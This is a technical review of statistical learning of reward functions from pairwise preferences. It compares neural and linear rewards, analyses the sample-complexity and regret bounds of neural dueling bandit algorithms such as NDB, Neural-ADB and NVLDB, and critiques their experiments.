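| 5 | 2 | 4.8 | 23 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 | 128 |
| 20 | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |

Some language models supply 4,096 inputs, and with that many, even the best possible rate gives a factor above 10³⁰⁸. Yet neural rewards learn from datasets of realistic size, so either the true rewards have more structure than smoothness alone, or the inputs vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions.

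### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

An upper bound guarantees that the error is no larger than a certain amount. The actual error may be much smaller, so the factor of 128 doesn't show that a neural reward needs 128 times as many comparisons.

Part of that factor comes from the proof. The likelihood peaks at the true reward, so a small error e in the reward lowers it by only about e², but the proof allows for a loss proportional to e. The proof also bounds the sampling error for every reward in F at once, which gives a term that shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the relevant term for rewards close to the true one shrinks like 1/n. Each shortcut replaces a term with its square root, and together they halve the exponent. Applied to a correct linear reward, the same argument would give a factor of 4 instead of 2.

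The better rate is also possible with comparisons. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, study a model in which each item has its own score and a neural network adds the effect of changing circumstances. Up to logarithmic factors, the network's part of the squared error falls at the best possible rate. Like the 2025 theorem, this result assumes that training finds the best fit, which gradient descent may not do.

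No method that assumes only smoothness can beat that rate. Suppose the reward has a small bump in every box, pointing either up or down. A bump of height h² is compatible with limited curvature, and only comparisons that involve its box reveal its direction. When the boxes are small enough, each has too few comparisons to distinguish up from down, so any learner will get many of the directions wrong. Charles Stone proved this formally for ordinary regression in 1982. The limit also applies to kernels, and to a linear reward whose designer keeps adding features as the data grow.

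The constants in the 2025 bound make it useless for planning a dataset. With d = 10 and β = 2, they include a factor of 81,000 (log n)². The bound rises until n reaches about 1.2 million and, with every other constant set to 1, falls below 1 only at about 10⁶⁵ comparisons. For 16,384 comparisons, the theorem requires a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep, far larger than any in the experiments.

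Zhu and colleagues gave an earlier bound on the error in the weights of a non-linear reward. It includes a term that more data can't remove, which is larger when the reward curves more sharply as the weights change. They leave open how to obtain a bound that goes to zero as the data grows. For neural networks, such a bound would require a different measure of error, since comparisons can't determine the weights. Luo, Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the error in the reward itself.

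### Rewards with simpler structure

Learning the reward takes far fewer comparisons if it is built from functions of only a few variables. Suppose it is a sum of 10 curves, one for each input, like the additive value functions of decision analysis. Each curve is a one-dimensional problem, so with β = 2, halving the squared error takes 2¹·²⁵, or about 2.4, times as many comparisons. Adding interactions between pairs of inputs raises this factor to 2.8.

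A reward that depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs also has a factor of about 2.4, even if the learner must find the weights. For ordinary regression, Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that suitably sparse deep networks achieve such rates, up to logarithmic factors, for functions composed of simpler ones. He also showed that wavelets, a standard set of fixed features, can give slower rates on these functions. Learned features have a statistical advantage here because a network can find a useful direction that a fixed feature map doesn't contain.

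All the test rewards in the experiments by Luo, Ge and colleagues have this simple form, because each depends on a single weighted sum of the transformed inputs. So the networks' success there is no evidence that they can learn an arbitrary smooth function of 10 inputs from 16,384 comparisons. The researchers' theorem can't explain that success either, because it doesn't use this structure.

### Do clear preferences help?

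As Sun and colleagues point out, a reward model only needs to put options in the right order. A moderate error does no harm if the best option leads by a wide margin. Luo, Ge and colleagues express this idea as a condition on the probability p that the best option beats a given alternative, which varies from one context to another:

$$\Pr\big(p - \tfrac12 \le t\big) \;\le\; c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} \qquad \text{for } 0 < t < \tfrac12.$$

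α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α means fewer near-ties. If p is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, α = 1/2 fits, and p is below 55% in a tenth of contexts. With α = 0.9, the exponent is 9. If the share of contexts where p is within t of 1/2 is (2t)⁹, for example, p is below 75% in only 0.2% of contexts.

Regret here is the average reward that the greedy policy loses. The theorem bounds it by a constant times the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). Without the condition, the power is 1/3. A higher power gives a tighter bound when the squared error is small. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes proportional to the squared error.

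This overstates the benefit of the margin condition, because the bound without it is weaker than necessary. A learner picks the wrong option only if its errors on the two options add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. The loss is therefore at most the sum of those errors, which gives a power of 1/2 without the condition. The published theorem improves on this only when α is above 1/2. Combining the simple argument with the margin condition gives a power of 1/(2 − α), which is better than 1/2 for every positive α. With 10 inputs, β = 2 and the best possible rate, halving the regret bound takes 128 times as many comparisons without the condition, 38 times with α = 1/2, and close to 11 times as α approaches 1.

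As with a linear reward, the error bound is also looser when preferences are clear. If people choose one option much more often than the other, the slope of the link function can be small, which makes the constant in the bound larger.

To test the role of clear preferences, Luo, Ge and colleagues blurred the labels of between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons by replacing the true choice probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. They then trained a network of depth 4 and width 64 and tested it on clean data. Blurring more labels led to higher regret and more variation between runs.

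The experiment is about label noise, although they see it as support for filtering out ambiguous comparisons. The blurred choices had no connection to the reward. If 80% of the choices are blurred, a slight preference shrinks to a fifth of its size, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many choices. Removing the blurred choices would reduce that to 5 times. A genuine near-tie is different, because an even split correctly shows that the two options have similar rewards. The margin condition also concerns the contexts in which the learner will have to choose, and deleting ambiguous training pairs doesn't make those choices clearer.

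### Which pairs to collect

Pukdee and colleagues bound accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learner ranks correctly, in a way that applies to linear and neural rewards alike. An error smaller than the true reward difference can't reverse a ranking. So, for any threshold k,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(\text{true difference} \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{\text{mean squared error in the differences}}{k^2}.$$

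If 95% of test pairs differ by at least 0.3 and the mean squared error is 0.01, accuracy is at least 95% − 11% = 84%.

The squared error in turn depends on connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of rewards in the model class, between their mean squared disagreement on the training pairs and their disagreement on the options that matter later. If it is close to zero, two rewards can fit the training pairs almost equally well and still disagree on the later options. Moving from a linear to a larger neural class can't raise connectivity, and the extra flexibility also adds to the error bound.

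Pukdee and colleagues checked both factors. In simulations with 16 options, they replaced the rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest differences. This raised accuracy, mainly when there were few comparisons. They also trained four linear heads on frozen language-model features, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and tested all four on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

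| Training data | Average reward difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite smaller reward differences, and its higher connectivity could explain this. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having the lowest connectivity. The effect of connectivity can't be separated from other causes using only four datasets that also differ in subject matter.

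The two factors can also conflict. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets in which a language model writes N answers, a judge picks the best, and a weaker answer serves as the loser. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the loser is a fresh random answer. The learned difference in reward between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles of quality is then about (N − 1) log(0.9/0.5), which is 0.6 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8. But as N rises from 2 to 8, the share of comparisons between two below-average answers drops from 12.5% to 0.2%, so the data contain little information about how to rank mediocre answers.

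The best N therefore depends on the number of comparisons. In the paper's simulations, larger N worked better with little data, but with 131,072 comparisons N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. But on UltraFeedback prompts, with a linear head and another reward model as the judge, smaller N never overtook larger N, and 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2.

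The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce because, it says, a knockout tournament finds the best of N answers in about log₂N comparisons, but log₂N is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 answers has 15 matches, so the 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 would take 30,720 pairwise judgements, compared with 8,192 for N = 2. The advice works only if a person can pick the best of 16 answers with much less effort than making 15 separate pairwise comparisons.

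### When does a neural reward overtake a linear one?

As comparisons accumulate, a linear reward with the wrong features approaches the best weighted sum of those features, but a squared error, A, remains however many comparisons are added. With 10 features and nearly even choices, its total squared error after n comparisons is about A + 40/n. A neural reward that relies only on smoothness, with 10 inputs and smoothness β = 2, has a squared error of c n^(−2/7), where c is a constant. The table sets c = 1 for illustration because nobody knows its value for real preferences.

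| Comparisons | Linear, A = 0 | Linear, A = 0.01 | Linear, A = 0.05 | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 1 million | 0.00004 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| 100 million | 0.0000004 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

With A = 0.05, the neural reward takes the lead at about 33,000 comparisons, and with A = 0.01 at about 10 million. If A is zero, it never does. Once 40/n is negligible, the crossover is at

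$$n \approx \left(\frac{c}{A}\right)^{1 + d/(2\beta)},$$

which here is (c/A)³·⁵. So if a designer finds features that halve the permanent error, the crossover comes 11 times later, whatever the value of c. If the true reward is a sum of separate curves and the network can exploit this, the crossover comes only 2.4 times later.

*Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared neural networks with a linear choice model on simulated choices and a US travel survey. More data improved the network's predictions but not the linear model's. The linear model remained competitive only when its designers knew the choice task completely and had fewer than 10,000 observations. That threshold reflects the tasks in this study and would change with the number of inputs and the quality of the features.

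In a more recent comparison, Luo, Fang and colleagues used 21,385 tennis matches among 389 players, with 66 features such as age, court surface and recent serving statistics. Each player also had a separate score. On later matches, the model predicted the winner 64.6% of the time with a neural effect of the features and 63.4% with a linear one. If smoothness were the only assumption, halving the squared error with 66 inputs and β = 2 would take about 185,000 times as much data. The network's small lead after so few matches suggests that the features affect results in a fairly simple but non-linear way.

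The crossover may also matter less for choosing options than for predicting choice probabilities. For example, if the true reward is the square of a single feature between 0 and 1, a linear reward ranks every pair of options correctly. A neural reward could then predict people's choices more accurately, but it could not pick a better option.

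## How does a bandit learner use a neural reward, and does it beat a linear one?

A bandit learner has to offer people options while its reward function is still inaccurate, so it needs both a prediction for each option and a measure of how much to trust that prediction. A neural dueling bandit gets both from the same network. In published simulations, neural learners have usually had lower regret than linear ones, but most of those simulations use rewards that no weighted sum of the raw features can fit.

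### Picking the two options

Verma and colleagues call their main algorithm NDB-UCB. In each round, it trains a network h on the past comparisons, using the logistic loss and a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. It then makes a greedy first choice, the option with the highest predicted reward:

$$x_1 = \arg\max_x\, h(x;\theta_t).$$

The second option has the highest sum of predicted reward and an uncertainty bonus:

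$$x_2 = \arg\max_x\, \big[h(x;\theta_t) + \nu\,\sigma(x, x_1)\big].$$

The number ν controls how much the learner explores. The bonus σ is large when past comparisons give little information about the difference between x and x₁:

$$\sigma(x,x_1) = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}}\;\left\|\frac{g(x)-g(x_1)}{\sqrt{m}}\right\|_{V^{-1}}, \qquad V = \frac{\lambda}{\kappa} I + \frac{1}{m}\sum_s \Delta g_s\,\Delta g_s^\top.$$

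Here g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights, taken at the starting weights, and Δg_s is the difference between the two options' gradients in round s. The network's width is m, the penalty's strength is λ, and the link function's smallest slope is κ.

The gradient replaces a feature list because it describes how the prediction for x changes when the weights change slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient is φ(x), so the bonus is the same, up to constants, as the uncertainty measure u in linear dueling bandits.

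Suppose a network predicts rewards of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for restaurants A, B and C, and its gradients have only two entries: (1, 0) for A, (0, 0) for B and (1, 2) for C. Past comparisons have mostly varied the first entry, so V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the remaining constants set to 1, the bonus is √(1/100) = 0.1 for B and √(4/4) = 1 for C. The totals are 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.4 for C, so the learner offers A and C, even though C has the lowest predicted reward.

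That comparison raises the second entry of V from 4 to 8, which cuts C's bonus to 0.71. If the predictions stay the same, C's total is 1.11 and A has the highest total, so the learner offers A twice. Verma and colleagues leave such rounds out of the training data because they contain no comparison. If A really is the best restaurant, offering it twice gives zero regret. If C is better, the learner will keep offering A until comparisons in other contexts change the network's predictions. To guard against this, the theory requires a ν large enough for the bonus to cover the likely error.

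The second algorithm, NDB-TS, uses Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks options at random according to how likely they are to be best. It still chooses the first option greedily. It then draws a random score for every option x from a normal distribution with mean $h(x;\theta_t) - h(x_1;\theta_t)$ and standard deviation νσ(x, x₁), and picks the option with the highest score as the second. In the first round of the example, C's score has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, while A's score is always zero. NDB-TS would therefore pair A with C about 21% of the time and with itself in nearly all other cases, whereas NDB-UCB always offers C.

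Fixing the first option also saves computation. With 50 chatbot answers to choose from, the learner has to evaluate 49 pairs instead of 1,225.

### What the experiments changed

Verma and colleagues tested a different version from the one they analysed. The tested version computes gradients at the network's current weights and recomputes them for all past options every round, so the features behind the bonus change as the network learns. Its penalty pulls the weights towards zero instead of their starting values. It retrains the network only every 20 rounds, with 50 gradient steps each time.

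They also set ν to 1. Their formula gives at least 7.9 for rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty strength of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, and it adds further terms for the complexity of the reward. The squared reward in their experiments has a much wider range, which makes κ smaller and the prescribed ν even larger. Setting ν to 1 therefore means less exploration than the guarantee requires, although it may work better in practice.

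The bonus takes a lot of computation. The test network has 2,800 weights, so V has 2,800 rows and columns, or about 7.8 million entries. A linear learner with the same five inputs needs a matrix with 25 entries. For applications that have to respond quickly, Verma and colleagues suggest retraining less often and replacing the bonus with occasional random choices.

### Choosing the context as well

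Neural-ADB, the active-learning algorithm in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adds a step at the start of each round. It looks for the context that contains the most uncertain pair of options,

$$c_t = \arg\max_c \max_{a,b}\, \|g(c,a) - g(c,b)\|_{V^{-1}},$$

and then picks two options for that context in the same way as NDB-UCB or NDB-TS. (The paper's formula has the raw features in place of the gradients g, but those have the wrong number of entries for V.) If past questions have all been about lunch, for example, Neural-ADB will probably ask about dinner next. The paper cites a result by Das and colleagues that choosing contexts uniformly at random can leave a shortfall that never goes away.

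Neural-ADB also requires the two options to be different. In the restaurant example, it would compare A with C again instead of offering A twice. This rule makes sense when the goal is an accurate final reward function, since comparing an option with itself would waste a question. In a bandit, the same rule would force the learner to keep offering an inferior option alongside the best one.

The selection rule favours options with high predicted rewards, even though the learner isn't penalised for asking about bad ones. According to the paper, comparisons among good options are more useful for finding the best. This reasoning fits the final policy, which picks the option with the highest predicted reward in each context and doesn't need an accurate ranking of the rest.

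### Using only the last layer

NVLDB, the algorithm in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, reduces the cost of the bonus. It trains the whole network but computes uncertainty only for the weights of the last layer. If ψ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers produce, the bonus for comparing x with x₁ is proportional to

$$\|\psi(x) - \psi(x_1)\|_{V^{-1}},$$

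where V is now built from differences in ψ. The network in the paper has as many final features as inputs, so with five inputs V has only 25 entries, like that of a linear learner.

NVLDB completed 2,000 rounds in an average of 1.71 minutes, about 28 times faster than NDB, which took 48.8 minutes. NVLDB's matrix is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than NDB's, but the learner still has to train the network, which limits the speed-up.

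The shortcut ignores uncertainty about the features. Suppose two restaurants differ only in how noisy they are, and the network hasn't yet learned to respond to noise. Their final features are the same, so the bonus is zero and doesn't lead the learner to compare them. The full gradients could still differ, because they include derivatives with respect to the weights that connect the noise level to the rest of the network.

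NVLDB also has three ways of picking a pair. The first is NDB's greedy-first rule. The second picks the pair with the highest sum of the two predicted rewards and the bonus. The third discards clearly inferior options and compares the most uncertain remaining pair, much like the linear algorithm MaxInP. Each has a Thompson sampling version, making six variants.

### Weighting comparisons by their noise

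The other change in NVLDB is to weight each comparison by the inverse of its estimated variance. If the network predicts that the first option will win with probability p, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{\max\{p(1-p),\ \epsilon^2\}},$$

where the small constant ε keeps the weight from becoming too large. An even comparison gets a weight of 4 and a 95% comparison a weight of 21. The same weights apply in V.

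Inverse-variance weighting makes sense for averaging numerical measurements, but it is harder to justify here. Under Bradley–Terry, an even comparison carries the most information about the reward difference, and the ordinary logistic loss already takes this into account. The paper notes that its weights are inversely proportional to the information in each comparison. The weights also make upsets very influential. If an option wins despite a predicted chance of only 5%, the weight is about 21 and the loss gradient with respect to the reward difference has size 0.95 × 21, or about 20, compared with 2 for either outcome of an even comparison.

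The weights also reduce exploration. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, every comparison has a weight of at least 4 if ε is at most 0.5. V therefore grows at least four times as fast, and the bonus soon falls to half its unweighted size or less. The experiments used an exploration coefficient of 1 both with and without weights, so their results can't separate the benefit of weighting clear choices more heavily from the benefit of exploring less.

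### When answers arrive late

Wang and colleagues adapt both linear and neural learners to choices that arrive late. A choice counts only if it arrives within a fixed number of rounds, which happens with a known probability ρ. The learners treat a missing choice as a loss for the first option until it arrives. If the choice arrives and the first option won, they weight that win by 1/ρ.

Suppose people prefer the first option in 73 out of 100 comparisons and ρ is 0.8. On average, 58.4 of the 73 wins arrive. Weighting each by 1.25 brings the total back to 73, so the estimated share is correct on average.

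It isn't clear why the correction should work better than training only on the choices that have arrived. In the paper's model, the delay doesn't depend on which option won, so those choices are a random sample and cause no bias. The correction also makes the estimate less precise, raising the variance of the estimated share by 54% in this example.

Even so, in all the paper's experiments, the corrected learners had lower regret than learners that ignored missing choices or filled them in with the model's predictions. Extra exploration may explain this. Recent choices that haven't arrived yet count against the first option, which the learner currently rates highest, so the highest-rated option may change more often.

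### The experiments

In all these studies, the experimenters simulated choices from a reward they knew. The table lists the tests and the features that any linear learners received.

| Test | True reward | Linear learners' features | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDB, synthetic | Squares and cosines | Raw inputs | Lower regret for neural learners |
| NDB, chatbot answers | Output of a trained reward model | Text embeddings | Better answers from neural learners |
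| Neural-ADB | Square, sine and cosine | Not stated | Lower average regret for Neural-ADB on all three |
| NVLDB, synthetic | Square, cosine and a quadratic form | Raw inputs | Lower regret for NVLDB |
| NVLDB, classification data | Category numbers | Features from the dataset | Mostly lower regret for NVLDB |
| Delayed feedback, linear | Weighted sum of the inputs | Raw inputs | No neural learner tested |
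| Delayed feedback, neural | Square and cube | No linear learner tested | Lower regret with the correction |
| Delayed feedback, prompts | Accuracy of a prompt | Not stated | Both types tested, but not against each other |

In the main NDB test, the learner chose from 5 options per round, each with 5 features. Verma and colleagues compared NDB-UCB and NDB-TS with CoLSTIM and with their linear versions, LinDB-UCB and LinDB-TS. They tuned the exploration coefficient for the linear versions and used the same value for the neural ones. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

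This gave the linear versions an advantage in tuning, but their regret still grew in proportion to the number of rounds. As shown earlier, the best linear reward on raw features can't tell options apart under the squared or the cosine reward, and no coefficient could have changed that. Further tests in the appendix changed only the height of the square and the height and frequency of the cosine, so those tests have the same limitation.

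NVLDB's synthetic tests also used 5 features, 5 options and 20 repetitions. The third reward, x⊤(ΘΘ⊤)x, equals (x·Θ)² because the supplement defines Θ as a list of d numbers. This is the squared reward divided by ten, so the linear learners in these tests, CoLSTIM and VACDB, also had no linear signal to learn.

NVLDB also had lower regret than NDB, but its network may have been trained more. NVLDB's network took 20 gradient steps after every round. NDB's published settings average 2.5 steps per round, and the comparison used the official NDB code unchanged. If that code kept the published settings, NVLDB's network took eight times as many training steps and was never more than one round out of date. Some of the improvement could then come from the training schedule rather than the new bonus or the weights.

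The learner's regret was higher with more features, even in longer runs. On the squared reward with 5 features and a network 500 units wide, one variant's average regret per round fell from 0.97 over 2,000 rounds to 0.39 over 10,000. With more features, the same variant averaged 9.49 over 2,000 rounds and 6.07 over 10,000. This larger number of features is given as 100 in the main text but 20 in the supplement. The supplement also describes options scaled to length 1 and weights between −1 and 1. Under those conditions, picking options at random would give an average regret below 6 per round, so the experiment can't have followed that description exactly.

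### Category labels as preferences

NVLDB's supplement adds three public classification datasets: Statlog (9 attributes), Magic (11) and Covertype (54). These datasets contain no human preferences, so NVLDB treats each category as an option and assigns preferences by category number. On Statlog, the higher-numbered category always wins. On the other two, the choice probability is a logistic function of the difference between the rewards assigned to the categories.

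These tests use real attributes with a less convenient shape than a square or a cosine. But the category numbers are labels, so the tests measure how quickly a learner can recognize categories from feedback on pairs. They don't show whether people's preferences are linear.

The best-known Statlog figures compare one NVLDB variant with the same method without noise weights, not a neural learner with a linear one. After 200 rounds, regret was 0.017 with the weights and 0.199 without them. The team used choices without randomness because weighting should help most when the variance is low. Human choices are rarely so consistent, and on some synthetic tasks the unweighted version did better.

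### Fairer comparisons

Neural-ADB's tests used 20 features, 10 options and 10 repetitions. Linear learners can partly fit one of its rewards, 2 sin(x·θ), because it rises with x·θ near zero and, unlike the square and the cosine, reverses sign when x does. If the weights in θ are random numbers between −1 and 1, as in the NDB test, x·θ typically varies by about 1.5 on either side of zero. The best weighted sum of the features then explains about half of the variation in the reward.

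The baselines were random selection and three earlier methods, AE-Borda, APO and AE-DPO, along with neural versions of some of them. The neural versions help separate the benefit of the network from the benefit of a better rule for picking questions. According to the paper, the UCB version of Neural-ADB had lower average shortfall and average regret than all the baselines on all three rewards. It also did best on the worst shortfall in any context, the quantity its theory covers, for the square and the sine but not for the cosine. With 20 features, cos(3x·θ) goes through several full waves over the usual range of x·θ, so even a network may find it hard to learn from a limited number of comparisons.

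None of these papers reports a linear learner with product features or identifies a baseline that used a kernel. AE-Borda may be an exception because the Neural-ADB paper groups it with methods that assume a linear reward but doesn't specify which features or kernel AE-Borda used in the tests.

The most realistic direct comparison is in the appendix to NDB. ChatGPT wrote 50 answers to each prompt, and the learner picked two of them. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turned each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers provided the true reward, which was used to simulate choices between the two answers.

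Both neural learners found answers with higher rewards than the linear and random learners did, and NDB-UCB did best. Here the linear learners had informative features, and nobody had designed the reward to make them fail. The test shows that a network can learn more than a linear head from Sentence-BERT embeddings when the true reward comes from another network, but not whether the same holds for human judgements. The choice of embedding also matters, because reward models usually end in a linear head. A linear learner given the true model's internal features could probably have represented the reward exactly.

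### What if the reward really is linear?

Only Wang and colleagues tested a truly linear reward, with 20 features and 20 options. All the learners in that test were linear, so it doesn't show how much regret a neural learner would have added. They tested neural learners on the rewards (x·θ)² and (x·θ)³, without a linear baseline.

The cubic reward would have been a useful test for a linear learner. Since (x·θ)³ rises whenever x·θ does, the weighted sum x·θ ranks all the options correctly. If the features are spread evenly in all directions and the pairs are random, a linear learner would find the direction of θ with enough data, and could then pick the best option every time.

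The same paper ran linear and neural learners on 29 tasks of finding a good prompt for a language model. Each task had 500 candidate prompts, and a prompt's reward was its accuracy on 50 examples. The linear and neural results appear in separate figures, and each figure compares only learners of the same type. The paper says the network captures non-linear patterns in the prompts, but these separate comparisons can't support that claim. Plotting both types on the same graph would have given direct evidence on a practical task.

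When the reward is linear, a neural learner should learn more slowly than a linear one but not be left with a permanent error, since a ReLU network can represent a weighted sum exactly. In the NDB setting, the linear learner has only 5 weights to estimate, while the network has 2,800, and the network's bonus may encourage comparisons in directions that don't affect the reward. How much slower the network learns depends on the training method and the exploration coefficient, and none of the four papers measured it.

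A linear learner could also handle some non-linear rewards if it were given products of the inputs as extra features. With 5 inputs, adding all 15 products of two inputs (including squares) gives 20 features, enough to represent both a linear and a squared reward. This doubles the √(dT log K) regret bound for linear learners. In the small synthetic tests, a linear learner with these 20 features would have been a much stronger baseline for the network than one with raw inputs. With 20 inputs, there would be 230 features and the bound would be 3.4 times as large as with raw inputs. Text embeddings have too many entries for this to be practical.

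## What do the guarantees for neural bandits assume?

Verma and colleagues prove that their neural bandit algorithms, NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, have sublinear regret under conditions on the data and the true reward that are stricter than they look. They treat a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features, so the usual argument for linear bandits applies almost unchanged. The networks in their experiments were far narrower than the proof assumes.

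### A wide network as a linear model

If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

$$h(x;\theta) \approx h(x;\theta_0) + g(x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where g(x) is the gradient at the starting weights. Verma and colleagues choose θ₀ so that h(x; θ₀) is zero for every option, which leaves a weighted sum of the entries of g(x).

In a wide network, the weights do stay close. Before training, every option has a predicted reward of zero, so each comparison adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The loss in the proof divides this sum by the width m and adds the penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖². Training shouldn't end with a higher loss than it started with, so after t comparisons

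$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2t\log 2}{\lambda m}}.$$

For a network with L layers of weights, the error of the linear approximation is then at most

$$\varepsilon = C\,L^3\sqrt{\log m}\;\Big(\frac{t}{\lambda}\Big)^{4/3} m^{-1/6},$$

where C is an unspecified constant. The proof also assumes that training reaches a point where the gradient of the loss is zero.

The true reward must also be linear in the gradients, but only for the options offered during the T rounds, K per round. A wide network has far more weights than there are options, so some set of weights reproduces all their rewards exactly, as long as the neural tangent kernel matrix H has no zero eigenvalue. Each entry of H measures the similarity of two options by the inner product of their gradients divided by the network width m, as m goes to infinity. Taken literally, the eigenvalue condition rules out offering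 the same option in the same context twice, because two rows of H would then be identical.

The exact fit may require large weights. The regret bound therefore contains a number B that must be at least

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathbf{h}^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{h}},$$

where **h** lists the true rewards of all TK options. B can be small when similar options have similar rewards. If each reward were instead an independent coin toss between −1 and 1, B² would have to be at least TK on average for a network with two hidden layers, and the regret bound would grow at least in proportion to T. So the theory accepts any bounded reward but gives a useful guarantee only for sufficiently smooth ones.

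### Effective dimension

A linear bandit's regret bound depends on the number of features. The gradient has one entry per weight, so counting entries would make the bound useless. Verma and colleagues use the effective dimension instead:

$$\tilde d = \log\det\Big(I + \frac{\kappa}{\lambda}H'\Big) = \sum_i \log\Big(1 + \frac{\kappa s_i}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad H' = \frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{i<j}\Delta g_{ij}(s)\,\Delta g_{ij}(s)^\top.$$

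Here Δg_ij(s) is the difference between the gradients of options i and j in round s, the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of H′, and κ is again the smallest slope of the link function. The inner sum covers every available pair, including pairs the learner never shows.

Suppose each of 1,000 rounds has 5 options, which makes 10,000 pairs in total. Suppose also that each gradient difference has a squared length of 1 after division by m, so the eigenvalues add up to 10,000, and that κ/λ is 0.1. If the differences spread evenly over 5 directions, the effective dimension is 5 log 201, or about 27, however many weights the network has. If they spread evenly over 1,000 directions, it is 1,000 log 2, or about 693.

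Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of both algorithms is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\kappa} + B\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}}\right)\sqrt{T\tilde d}.$$

The first part is d̃√T/κ. Dividing it by T leaves d̃/(κ√T), which shrinks to zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. In the five-direction example, going from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds raises d̃ from 27 to 50 and √T from 32 to 316, so the condition holds. If d̃ grew like T^0.6, the bound would grow like T^1.1, and the theorem couldn't guarantee that the algorithm does well, though it still might.

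Even in the favourable case, the bound is loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, B = 1, λ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the full formula gives a regret bound of about 20,000 after 1,000 rounds, when the worst possible regret is 2,000. The bound falls below the worst possible regret only after roughly 400,000 rounds. The prescribed amount of exploration also depends on d̃, and therefore on options that haven't arrived yet.

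### How wide is wide enough?

Verma and colleagues make the network wide enough for the approximation error ε to be of order 1/T. Since ε grows like T^(4/3) and shrinks like m^(−1/6), this requires

$$m^{1/6} \ge T^{4/3}\times T = T^{7/3}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge T^{14},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For T = 1,000, the width is 10⁴². A network with two hidden layers of that width would have about 10⁸⁴ weights, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An error of order 1/√T in each round would add only √T to the total regret, but even that would require a width of T¹¹ in this step.

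The networks in the experiments had a width of 50. At that width and with λ = 1, the formula for ε gives about 280,000 times C after 1,000 rounds, which is too large to be useful for estimating rewards between −1 and 1.

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* lowers the required network width to order T⁶ for NVLDB, which measures uncertainty only in the last layer. For T = 1,000 rounds, that is 10¹⁸, while the main experiments use a width of 100. With numerical rewards, an explicit formula for the best last-layer weights limits their size. Comparisons give no such formula, so the proof starts with a loose limit that grows like √t, then uses the network's width to tighten it to one that doesn't grow with t. If the limit could be established without this step, a width of order T³ would be enough, as it is for similar methods with numerical rewards.

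These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Narrow networks did well in the simulations, probably because they learned useful features. The wide-network theory excludes feature learning, so it can't explain their success.

### The error from learning features

NVLDB's regret bound shows the effect of changing features as a separate term:

$$\sqrt{dT} \;+\; d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\sigma_t^2} \;+\; \frac{T d^3}{m^{1/6}}\,D^{4/3}.$$

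Here d is both the number of inputs and the number of final features, σₜ² is the variance of the choice in round t, and D measures the gap between the true rewards and the network's predictions, in the geometry of the neural tangent kernel. The paper assumes D stays bounded as T grows.

The last term arises because the algorithm measures uncertainty as if its features were fixed, although they have changed since earlier comparisons. For any fixed width, this term is proportional to T. With 5 inputs, a width of 100, 2,000 rounds and D = 1, it is about 116,000, although regret cannot exceed 4,000. With a width of T⁶, the term shrinks to d³ and no longer grows with T.

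The paper argues that accumulated feature errors keep neural learners from the regret of order d that variance-aware linear methods reach when choices are almost free of noise. Its own bound supports this for narrow networks. At the required width, however, the feature term no longer grows, and √(dT) is what remains when every σₜ is zero. That term is probably a result of how NVLDB weights comparisons. The algorithm never treats a variance as smaller than ε² (this ε is a setting of the algorithm, not the approximation error above), and the standard argument then gives a noise-free regret of order

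$$\Big(\sqrt d + \frac1\epsilon\Big)\sqrt d\;\epsilon\sqrt T = d\,\epsilon\sqrt T + \sqrt{dT},$$

which is at least √(dT) for every ε. VACDB, the linear method, eliminates options in stages and has no such term, so a staged neural method might avoid it too.

This matters mainly for choice models other than Bradley–Terry, since Bradley–Terry choices between options with bounded rewards always keep some noise.

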